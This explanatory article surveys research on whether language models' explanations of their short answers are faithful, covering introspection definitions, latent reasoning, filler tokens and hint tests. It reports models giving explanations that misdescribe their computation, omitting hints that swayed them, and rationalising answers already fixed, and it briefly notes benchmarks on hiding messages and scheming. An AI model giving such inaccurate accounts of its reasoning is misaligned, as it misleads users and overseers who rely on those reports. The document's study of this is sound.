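# Can language models report the reasoning behind their short answers?

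## What it means for a model to report its own reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to how likely it is to follow everything before it. A user can ask the model to answer with a single letter, word or number, and then ask it why it gave that answer. The explanation is usually fluent and sensible, but researchers disagree about whether it describes the processing that led to the answer. Some think the model composes the explanation afterwards from the visible text and a general knowledge of what good reasons look like. Others have found signs that models can draw on some of their own internal states, within narrow limits. A third view is that the faults in a short explanation are mostly omissions and seldom errors.

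Suppose an employer gives a model a job advertisement and an application and asks whether to interview the candidate, yes or no. The model answers "No." When asked why, it replies that the advertisement requires five years of experience and the candidate has two. That may well be the reason, but the employer cannot tell from the reply, because anybody with the same two documents could have written it without knowing how the model works. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, makes the general point that conversation alone cannot distinguish introspection from confabulation, which is the invention of a plausible account in place of the real one.

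Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studies the same exchange in a simpler form. A model picks one option in a multiple-choice question, then continues a text that ends "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The network produces the explanation in a later run, with the answer already in the text, and nothing guarantees that this run draws on whatever caused the choice. People still use such explanations to debug a model's behaviour, or simply trust them, and both uses assume some causal connection between the two runs.

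### Three kinds of brevity

The "No" in the example is a *direct answer* if the model wrote nothing before it. It is a *short reply* if the model first wrote out its working, called a chain of thought, and then showed the user only a line or two at the end, as many current systems do. The two look identical on the screen. With a short reply, the chain of thought may contain reasons, and someone with access to it can compare the model's later explanation against it, though how accurately it records the reasoning is a separate question. A direct answer has no such text to check, since any reasons existed only as numbers inside the network.

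The explanation can also be short. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, had a model finish a reflection on one of its own settings with the single word HIGH or LOW. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, measured the probability a model gave to the word "yes", or to a particular digit, as a report on its own state. These limits apply to the self-report, regardless of how much work went into the answer. For example, an employer can demand a ten-word reason for a "No" that took three pages of hidden working, or an essay defending a "No" that took none.

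### How a transformer produces a token

Most language models today are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. It uses a lookup table to convert each token into a list of numbers. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares this list to a dictionary entry, because "bank" has the same list whether the text is about a river or a vault. The network also adds information about the token's position in the text.

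The list then passes through a stack of layers (64 in the model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used). Each layer transforms the list by arithmetic and, through an operation called attention, mixes in information from the lists at earlier positions. For example, attention can add to the list for "bank" the information that "river" came three words before. A mask blocks attention to later positions, so information flows only forwards through the text. The lists at every layer and every position are the model's activations.

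After the last layer, the network converts the final list of numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling routine then draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats for the next position. A setting called temperature controls how likely the routine is to draw less probable tokens.

A forward pass, which is one trip through the model's layers, has a fixed number of steps because the number of layers is fixed. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* notes that a single pass therefore cannot solve problems that inherently require many sequential steps. A chain of thought gets around this limit by writing intermediate results into the text, where the next pass can use them. A direct answer relies only on the processing of the prompt and one sample drawn at the end of it.

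If the network gave "No" a probability of 70 percent and "Yes" 30 percent, nothing in the network explains why the random draw produced "No" this time. An accurate explanation could at most cover why "No" was more likely.

### What a later "why?" can reach

The sampled token passes on only its identity. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, calculate that one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 17, bits of information. When the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no", the maximum is one bit. The token does not preserve the 70–30 split or the considerations behind it.

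A model explaining a direct answer has access to more than a stranger who finds the "No" in a transcript, because the network keeps the intermediate results of attention for every earlier position in a store called the key-value cache. The undated essay *information flow in transformers*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, describes this store as a series of memory blocks, one for each layer, with a cell in each block for every position in the text. When the network processes a new token, each layer reads the cells that the same layer filled at earlier positions. Even if the operator discards the cache between two turns of a conversation, the same model run over the same text computes the same contents again. So when the employer types "Why?", the activations at the position that produced "No" are available to the model.

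*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls past activations "depth-frozen", meaning that a computation at layer ℓ can draw only on what earlier positions computed below layer ℓ. In a 64-layer model, a result that emerged at layer 20 is available to the 44 layers above it. A result that emerged at layer 60 is available to only four, which have to pick it up and turn it into a choice of words. The top layer's output never enters the cache. In nostalgebraist's description, later layers get more heavily processed data but have fewer layers left in which to work on it.

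This restriction has measurable effects on two-step questions, such as those asking for the capital of the country where a person was born. In 2024 experiments by Biran and colleagues, cited by Tirosh and colleagues, models sometimes worked out the first step in such a late layer that too few layers remained for the second. Copying the result back into an earlier layer corrected up to 66 percent of these failures. If a model's reason for answering "No" also forms in a late layer, the model might have trouble reporting it, though this extrapolates from question answering to self-explanation.

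Information from a model's later layers can return to its earlier layers only through the text it generates. Once the model begins an explanation, each word it writes goes back in at the first layer and passes through all the others. If the first few words pick up real information about the model's reasoning from the cached activations, later words can develop it, which is impossible in a one-word self-report.

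Pearson-Vogel and colleagues directly tested whether cached activations can influence a later answer. They altered a model's activations while it processed the first turn of a conversation, removed the alteration, and then asked the model whether there had been one. When the prompt explained how a model could access its cached activations, the probability of "yes" was 39.9 percent after an alteration and 0.8 percent without one. Without that explanation, the probabilities were 0.3 and 0.2 percent. The cache contained information about the alteration under both prompts, but without the explanation it barely affected the output.

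So it is physically possible for a model to access the reasons for its earlier answer, but not guaranteed. Often, it is easier for the model to work out what would justify a "No" from the advertisement and the application, which are still in the conversation, without using anything it computed the first time. Because the same network produces both the answer and the explanation, the explanation may even match the original reasons.

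All this holds for the standard design. Tirosh and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both train experimental models of up to about a billion parameters that feed information from the top layers back to the bottom ones at each step. Wang and colleagues find that their models often write shorter reasoning, presumably because less of it has to be put into words. Such a design could let more information about the model's reasoning reach a self-report, but it would also leave less written reasoning to check the report against.

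### Three strengths of introspection

When researchers ask whether models can introspect, they do not all mean the same thing, and some of their disagreement comes down to that.

Comșa and Shanahan propose a deliberately undemanding definition of introspection, which they call lightweight. A model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model, and if a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. The model need not be conscious or observe its internal states directly. In one of their two test cases, they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The account included brainstorming, mental pictures, and reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan judge that the account mimics how human writers describe their work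 and is not introspection.

In their other case, they set Gemini 1.0 Pro to a low or high temperature (0.5 or 1.5, on a scale from 0 to 2). They prompted it to write a sentence about elephants, reflect on that sentence, and end with a verdict of HIGH or LOW on its temperature. At the low setting, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and concluded LOW. At the high setting, it wrote about hordes stampeding across flood plains for love and concluded HIGH. The temperature influenced the verdict through the sentence, so the state being reported helped cause the report. They count this as a minimal but legitimate example, while granting that the verdicts are not always right.

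Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this is too broad. If an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up, the person can correctly report a fever. A causal chain links the fever to the report, but nobody would call this introspection, because anyone in the room could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that the model must learn about its own state by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation is needed because an outsider with a copy of the model and enough computing power could in principle recover every activation, so no report would meet a definition that required facts hidden from everyone else.

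They also reran the temperature test on four newer models. The models almost always reported HIGH after a request for a "crazy" sentence and LOW after a request for a factual one, regardless of the real setting. A model also judged its own temperature no better than other models did from the same prompt and sentence. This seems to be reasonable evidence against the temperature example, but it leaves open whether models have privileged access to something else.

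Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) propose the most demanding sense in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. They accept that privileged access is necessary for introspection but deny that it is sufficient. Every output of a language model depends on its activations. A model that labels a film review as positive reads the label off its internal representation of the review, and no one calls that introspection. In the strong sense, they argue, introspection is a second-order process, a computation whose input is a representation of another computation in the same system. Such a process should be separable from the one it monitors and should fail in its own way. A failure in the first-order process makes the answer wrong, whereas a failure in the monitoring can leave the answer right but the confidence attached to it off.

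Singh and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether human introspection works like this. On a rival view, people know their own minds by inference, using the same methods they use to understand other people's. Lindsey adds that it is not obvious how any of the philosophical definitions should map onto a transformer's mechanisms.

The employer's question doesn't require the strong sense, since a report could be accurate and useful without a dedicated monitor behind it. But even the lightweight sense is harder to satisfy here than in the temperature case. Temperature affects a whole visible sentence, whereas the grounds for a direct answer leave only one bit in the text. The explanation can therefore depend causally on those grounds only through the cached activations. A correct account that the model worked out afresh from the two documents would not qualify, because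 the documents would cause both the answer and the explanation, with no causal link from one to the other.

### Faithful and complete

An explanation can be unfaithful or incomplete, however it was produced. It is *faithful* if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer, and *complete* if it includes every factor that affected the answer.

Suppose that the candidate's file also contained a note from an earlier reviewer, "not a good fit". Someone reruns the model with small changes to the file. Without the note the answer becomes "Yes". With the note back in place and six years of experience instead of two, the answer is again "Yes". Correcting the spelling mistakes in the cover letter changes nothing. So the experience and the note both mattered, and the spelling did not. The model's explanation, that the candidate lacks the required experience, is then faithful and incomplete.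 An explanation that listed the experience, the note and the spelling would be complete and unfaithful, since one of its reasons played no part. (Reruns are an imperfect guide. Had either the note or the lack of experience been enough by itself, removing one of them would have changed nothing, although both pointed towards "No".)

An explanation can be true but incomplete. An employer who hears only about the experience, for example, will never learn that a stray remark tipped the decision. A researcher who plants such a remark and counts how often explanations mention it is measuring completeness, so a missing mention does not show that the reasons given were false.

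The explanation also does not show what happened inside the network. As Eftekharizadeh points out, the run that wrote the explanation may never have engaged with the note, or the note may have influenced that run without being mentioned. Both cases can produce the same transcript, and telling them apart requires measuring the activations.

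## How much reasoning happens behind a short answer

When a model names Paris as the capital of France, there is almost nothing to explain beyond the retrieval of a fact. Explanations matter more when the answer took several steps, because the model can describe those steps correctly or incorrectly. When the model answers directly, any such steps happen in its activations, and researchers have tried to find out how much reasoning can happen there.

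### A two-step question

Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A person would recall that she was born in 1984, then that the 1984 Games took place in Los Angeles, and answer "the United States". The year appears in neither the question nor the answer, so a model that reaches the answer the same way has to compute something that stands for 1984 in its lower layers and use it in higher layers to look up the host.

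A correct answer does not prove that the model did this. Johansson is American, so her name probably appears near "United States" many times in the training text, and the United States is a decent guess for any question about Olympic hosts. Yang and colleagues leave out questions whose starting point and answer might have occurred together in the training text, to prevent such shortcuts.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, so that the models could not have memorised the answers and had to combine two facts to get them right. The models failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was invented and the other was real. So models can take two reasoning steps without writing them out, but only with some pairs of facts.

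Longer chains are possible too. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave small systems of equations to DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large models whose activations anyone can inspect. For example, if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? On paper, someone would write 102, 81, 243 and 164. Without writing out any steps, DeepSeek V3 got 31 percent of these problems right and Kimi K2 got 18 percent.

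Brauer and colleagues then looked for the intermediate numbers with a technique called the logit lens. It applies the network's final step directly to the activations from a middle layer, skipping the layers in between, to show which tokens are already likely at that point. Across 500 problems, DeepSeek V3's activations at the answer position contained the early quantities in lower layers and the answer in higher ones, so the model was doing the arithmetic in order within a single forward pass.

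### Measuring hidden reasoning in human time

Counting steps only works for questions that divide neatly into steps. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a 2026 study by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, instead uses the time a person would need. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the study on its blog. The study's measure, the 50 percent time horizon, comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines that horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert takes, that an AI system has an even chance of completing.

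Ward and colleagues applied this to answers without a chain of thought. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), and used prompts and restrictions on the output format to stop the models from writing any reasoning before they answered. The 43 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) covered mathematics, coding, general knowledge, tool use and safety-related subjects such as hiding messages in text. The main estimate uses only questions with short answers, because a model can write out some of its working in a longer one.

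Ward and colleagues took the human times for some benchmarks from existing records and ran small trials for others. For the rest, they had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the times after seeing examples of real ones. Each time is meant to be the average for a person with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model.

They then fitted a logistic curve for each model, which falls from near-certain success on quick questions to near-certain failure on long ones:

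p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a log t + b))

Here t is the time a human takes to answer a question, and p is the model's chance of answering it correctly. The fit sets a and b to match the model's results as closely as possible. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, which happens when a log t + b = 0. Because the curve uses the logarithm of time, going from one minute to two counts as much as going from 30 minutes to 60.

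As a second measure of difficulty, Ward and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini, which does write a chain of thought, attempt each question eight times. For each question, they took the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt, then fitted the same kind of curve to those counts.

Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 has a time horizon of about 3 minutes, or about 1,500 o3-mini reasoning tokens. Models' time horizon under this condition has doubled every 373 days since 2019 (95 percent interval: 167 to 691 days), or every 437 days when measured in tokens. Earlier work found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models may reason in writing. Ward and colleagues say the two trends separated after GPT-4 because most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning.

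The 3-minute figure is much less precise than it sounds. A follow-up from September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, gives its 95 percent interval as 0.84 to 62 minutes. The human times are probably the weakest part of the estimate, since a language model guessed some of them and others came from small trials. The doubling time stays roughly the same when Ward and colleagues use only measured times, which supports the trend but leaves the current horizon uncertain.

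Even accurate human times would be an imperfect measure of reasoning, because a person may need minutes to remember something that a model retrieves at once. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions test recall. The average also hides how much a model's ability varies between tasks. Without a chain of thought, GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent on an arithmetic benchmark but 3 percent on KenKen, a number puzzle similar to sudoku. The token measure avoids human times, but it depends on how wordy o3-mini is and leaves out every question o3-mini could not solve.

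Ward and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound, because models that normally reason at length may perform below their ability when they have to answer at once.

The follow-up tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on 37 of the same benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of them. This left too few hard questions to show where its success falls off, and the curve for short-answer questions gave an implausible horizon of 2.5 hours. The testers then added ten imaginary benchmarks of tasks that take people 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes. Removing the benchmarks on which Astra's scores hardly varied gave about 9 minutes instead. The testers concluded that the horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes.

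The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated 30 minutes using only mathematics problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cites the institute's results as a sign that the horizon may have grown about tenfold, and says Astra can do far more without a chain of thought than earlier models. The exact number depends heavily on assumptions, but the improvement is hard to doubt. Astra answered 77 percent of competition mathematics problems correctly without a chain of thought, compared with 39 percent for GPT-5.5.

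### Filler tokens

Filler tokens are text that contains no information about the problem, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, placed between the question and the answer. The network computes activations at every position, so filler gives it more positions in which to work on the question before it answers. In Brauer and colleagues' tests, filler in front of the question did not help, presumably because those positions cannot draw on a question that comes after them. Filler is a poor substitute for a chain of thought because it is the same whatever the network computes, so it cannot carry a result from the top layers back to the bottom.

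Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a chain of thought helps simply because it makes the text longer. They replaced the reasoning with filler, strings of dots up to the length of the longest chain of thought they had collected, and the models of the time gained nothing from it. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, report that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common benchmarks with filler than without it. They found that filler could match a chain of thought on certain artificial tasks, but according to Brauer and colleagues, the small models in those experiments needed special training to use it.

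Many newer models benefit without such training. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 of them by inserting the numbers from 1 to 100 before the answer. The Claude and Qwen results below come from that paper, and the others from Brauer and colleagues.

| Model | Task | Correct without filler | Correct with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
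| Claude Opus 4.5 | Arithmetic with 5 to 7 nested operations | 45.8% | 57.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Multiplying two 4-digit numbers | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | Multiplying two 4-digit numbers | 69.6% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Adding a given number to a recalled fact | 54% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Systems of equations | 31% | 61% |
| Kimi K2 | Adding two recalled facts | 27% | 36% |

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher cited by Baherwani and colleagues, found in 2025 that repeating the question can also help. A repeated question differs from dots in that every word of the second copy can draw on the whole of the first. In the September follow-up, 500 counting tokens used as filler also raised GPT-6 Astra's score on competition mathematics by 12.4 percentage points, though filler made the model do worse on a benchmark about strategic scheming.

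A model can score better with filler without reasoning at the filler positions. In one of their multiplication tests with Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues blocked those positions from attending to the question, and the filler still helped, so the model was not doing extra work on the question there. The filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention.

Brauer and colleagues have more direct evidence from DeepSeek V3. They paired questions that added the same number to different facts, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 and another person's age at death plus 93. They then copied the cached activations at the filler positions from the first question into the second. This raised the first question's answer from about 96th to about 11th among the model's candidate tokens for the second question, and the model gave that answer in 13 percent of cases. The filler positions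 therefore held information about the recalled fact, and the model's answer depended on it.

### What an explanation could get wrong

Brauer and colleagues also had the models add two factual numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). With the logit lens, they found one number at the early filler positions, the other at later positions, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. They found the same three values in the same places using a second method of reading activations, from a 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues of a "global workspace" in language models. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, both atomic numbers were usually still there but the sum was missing.

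Suppose the model gives a wrong total and a user asks what happened. An accurate explanation would be that it recalled both numbers but failed to add them. Saying that it misremembered the atomic number of tungsten would sound just as plausible but be false. Brauer and colleagues' measurements show what an accurate explanation would have to include, though they did not ask their models for explanations.

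An explanation written after the answer could also be mathematically correct, with the right numbers, and still misdescribe how the model used them. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its working for the systems of equations, each intermediate number appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it down. With filler, the numbers were spread over many positions, in a pattern closer to that of a direct answer. Brauer and colleagues caution that this comparison is visual and covers only one task.

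The same uncertainty applies to the employer's "No". A person might take a few minutes to compare a job advertisement with an application, and current models can do roughly that much reasoning without writing anything down. Ward and colleagues think three minutes' worth of reasoning might be enough for some one-off decisions, such as whether to comply with an instruction. But they measure how much models can do unseen, and a model may do less in a particular case. It may have added up the candidate's years of employment and compared the total with the requirement, or it may have reacted to a single phrase in the cover letter. It could give the same explanation either way. Checking the explanation would also be harder than with the atomic numbers, because Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose intermediate results are single numbers or names, rather than something like an overall impression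 of a candidate.

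## The view that explanations are constructed after the fact

On this view, a model asked why it gave an answer writes a new justification, the one a person would probably give, regardless of what produced the answer. Psychologists have made a similar claim about people since Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977).

The best general argument for this view is that a language model can learn to predict human text without learning how its own network works. The text contains many explanations, so the model has to learn what people say about their reasons, but those people were not describing the model's network. Later training, in which people or other models rate its replies, does not obviously help, because the raters usually see only the text. They can reward an explanation for being sensible, but not for matching the activations that produced the answer. A model might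 still pick up some ability to describe its own processing as a by-product, so the argument needs evidence from actual models.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the prompt "Answer in one word. What is 36+59?" It answered 95. They then asked, "Briefly, how did you get that?" The model replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). Both the answer and the explanation were given in response to prompts that asked for brevity.

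To find out how the model had reached 95, Lindsey and colleagues needed a readable version of its activations. A single unit in a network often takes part in many unrelated computations, so they trained a second network to imitate the model using units called features. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. An attribution graph shows which features were active on a prompt and how they influenced each other and the answer. Because the graph describes the second network, the team tests the graph's predictions by suppressing or swapping features in Claude itself.

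The graph for 36 + 59 contains two paths that run in parallel:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 feed into a "lookup table" feature for that pair of digits, which feeds into a feature for sums ending in 5.

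The two results together give the answer, since the closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

In the schoolbook method, the carried 1 turns eight tens into nine. The graph shows no carrying step, because the tens digit comes from the estimate of the whole sum. The model's explanation is partly right, since looking up the last digit of 6 + 9 is much like adding the ones, but the model does not seem to have used the rest of the method it described. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the 95 in the conversation itself and found the same features as for the bare sum, so the model did not switch methods when the question came in words.

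They also have evidence that the lookup feature affects the model's output. The model uses it to complete some journal citations, where adding the volume number to the year before the journal's founding gives the year of publication. For volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, the sum is 1959 + 36, and the model predicts 1995. When the team replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

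Lindsey and colleagues use the training argument to explain the mismatch. They say the model learned to explain sums in one way and to do them in another. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, is more tentative. It suggests that the model may have learned to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic "in its head".

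The case establishes a mismatch for only one model and one operation. Lindsey and colleagues present their examples as existence proofs and say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They traced what caused the model to answer 95 but not what caused it to write "carried the 1", so the claim about where the explanation came from is an inference, though a natural one. The model may also have taken "how did you get that?" as a request to show that 95 is correct, as a teacher might mean it, and carrying the 1 does show that. The word "briefly" explains the mismatch less well, because a shortened account of the two paths would leave things out but would not add a carry.

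The same research also found written reasoning that did match the activations. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its features represented the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. If the prompt hinted at an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and chose steps that led to it. Whether the written reasoning matches may therefore depend on whether the model can do what it describes, although the method captures only a fraction of the computation and could have missed something.

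### Planted hints

Interpreting one attribution graph takes a few hours of human effort, even for a short prompt. Hint tests can cover thousands of questions because they need only the text. The researcher adds a cue to the question, then checks whether the cue changes the answer and whether the model's explanation mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an influential early test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They altered prompts to favour a particular answer, for example by adding text that suggested it, and had models write out their reasoning. According to *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), the alterations changed the models' answers, but the models never mentioned the alterations in their explanations.

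Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. They planted hints in benchmark questions and measured how often the models revealed that they had used them. Jo gives the rate as 25 to 39 percent, but *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives it as less than 20 percent. The two summaries probably average over different models or types of hint. By either figure, most of the chains of thought left out a hint that had affected the answer.

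Both experiments used models that are now several generations old. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) describes a similar test run in December 2025 on 11 newer models. Each multiple-choice question contained a hint towards a wrong option, either a tag marking that option as verified or a remark that a usually correct user believed it. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7 percent of 1,908 trials. The rate was 2 percent for GPT-5.2 and 48.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes 99.4 percent of the time.

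The results do not establish Mehta's conclusion that models see the hints and choose not to report them. The 20.7 percent covers every trial with a hint, including those in which the hint did not change the answer and there was no influence to report. The hint was also still in the conversation when the model got the follow-up question, so a model that constructs its explanations afterwards would say yes just by rereading it.

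Mehta also told models to report any hints they found. Software counted these reports by searching replies for words such as "hint" and "notice", and it found them in 68.2 percent of trials that contained no hint. This figure may overstate how often models invented hints, because the search could have counted a reply such as "I notice no hints" as a report of one.

If models knew how hints affected them, they might also be able to predict those effects. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues found that a model was no better than other models at predicting whether a hint would sway its answers.

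These results fit the view well. People seldom justify an answer by saying that they followed a tag, so a model that imitates human justifications would leave the tag out. But *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

### Judgements of grammar

A more direct test is to look for privileged access. If a model constructs its self-reports from the visible text and general knowledge, they should be no more accurate than an outsider's account of the model based on the same text.

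Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this with pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so its preference between two sentences S₁ and S₂ can be measured directly:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

They also asked each model which sentence was better English, allowing only "1" or "2" as a reply. They calculated a second measure, ΔMeta, by taking the difference between the log probabilities of the two replies and averaging it over both orders of the sentences. ΔMeta in effect measures which sentence the model picks when asked, whereas ΔDirect measures which one it would write.

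If a model's stated judgements draw on its own probabilities, its ΔMeta should follow its own ΔDirect more closely than it follows another model's. But it could also do so because the other model learned something different about English. Song and colleagues therefore included near-twins, models that differ only in the random numbers their training started from. If a model has privileged access, its ΔMeta should follow its own ΔDirect more closely than it follows its twin's.

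Song and colleagues tested 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. The models did better than chance by both measures, so they could understand the question. But the correlation between a model's stated judgements and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and it was not significantly higher than the correlation with a twin's probabilities. After adjusting for how similar the models were, the researchers found that models' judgements matched their own probabilities slightly less well than expected.

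They repeated the test with a simpler task, choosing the better of two words to continue a text. Some of the texts were nonsense sentences or random strings of words. Because these have no correct continuation that could make all the models agree, a model's own preferences have more room to show. The models again had no special access to their own probabilities.

This counts against privileged access because a model's stated judgement seems to come from knowledge of English that similar models share. The network computes next-token probabilities on every forward pass. If a model cannot report even those, it seems less likely that it can report the considerations behind a choice.

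However, the prompts are questions about English, not about the model, so a model can answer them correctly by using its knowledge of grammar instead of its own probabilities. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that their result is null and that larger, closed models might do better. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes the result as a failure by some smaller models, but Song and colleagues found the same result when they looked only at models with at least 70 billion parameters.

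The temperature experiments by Song, Lederman and colleagues avoid the problem with the prompts, because the question is about the model's own setting. They also varied the subject of the sentence the model wrote, and three of the four models reported HIGH more often after writing about unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) than after writing about elephants. The subject has no effect on the temperature, so the models were apparently guessing from the text. Their guesses about their own temperature were no better than chance.

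### Answers that form before the reasoning

A chain of thought can be an after-the-fact explanation even though it comes before the answer. The model's answer may already be fixed when it starts to write, in which case the chain of thought justifies the answer instead of producing it.

Cox and colleagues looked for such early answers in five small models that were not trained as reasoning models. The models answered yes-or-no questions after thinking step by step. For each model, the researchers recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning began and averaged them separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of activations. The researchers scored new questions by how closely their activations pointed in that direction.

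The table gives the results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Task | Example | AUC across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | A soldier at Iwo Jima speaks into an iPhone | 0.988–1.000 |
| Judging social behaviour | Keeping things clean | 0.993–0.998 |
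| Judging sports statements | Kylian Mbappe went in studs up | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | Which of three books is leftmost? | 0.688–0.878 |

Prediction was weakest for logical deduction, where a chain of thought also improved accuracy most. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy, for example, rose from 65.4 to 89.6 percent. On these questions, the models probably worked out much of the answer as they wrote.

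To test whether the early signal affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added the "yes" or "no" direction to the activations while the model wrote its response. This often reversed the answer, and more often than adding a random direction of the same size. Sometimes the reasoning changed to support the new answer. One model, pushed towards "yes" on a sports question, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model stated true premises and then drew the wrong conclusion from them.

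The Messi example fits this view, since the model invented a reason for an answer that the experimenters had imposed. But this pattern was not the most common result. Another model classified the reasoning behind a sample of 200 reversed answers. It labelled 47 as invented premises with a valid conclusion, 40 as true premises with an invalid conclusion, and 108 as wrong on both counts. Strong interventions may have damaged the reasoning. Cox and colleagues also kept intervening while the model wrote its final answer, so part of the effect may have bypassed the reasoning.

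The models seem to start with a strong leaning toward an answer, but the reasoning text can still overturn it. When Cox and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with dots, the models changed at most 20 percent of their answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. When the researchers substituted misleading reasoning, the models changed 52 to 78 percent of their answers about anachronisms, the task on which the early signal was almost perfect.

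The results were weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested. Its early activations predicted the answer well only for anachronisms, and adding the direction hardly ever changed the answer. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out most of their answers in the chain of thought, which their training rewards them for using.

Other studies of reasoning models have had mixed results. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied decisions about whether to call an external tool. They could sometimes predict the decision before the model wrote any reasoning tokens. Altering the model's activations reversed 7 to 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the chain of thought often rationalised the new decision. Whether to call a tool may be easier to decide immediately than the answer to a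 logic problem.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning models typically settle on an answer partway through the chain of thought, often in a single step. Later steps leave the probability of the answer unchanged, and stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55 percent with little loss of accuracy. A model can therefore use the early part of its chain of thought to work out an answer and the rest to justify it.

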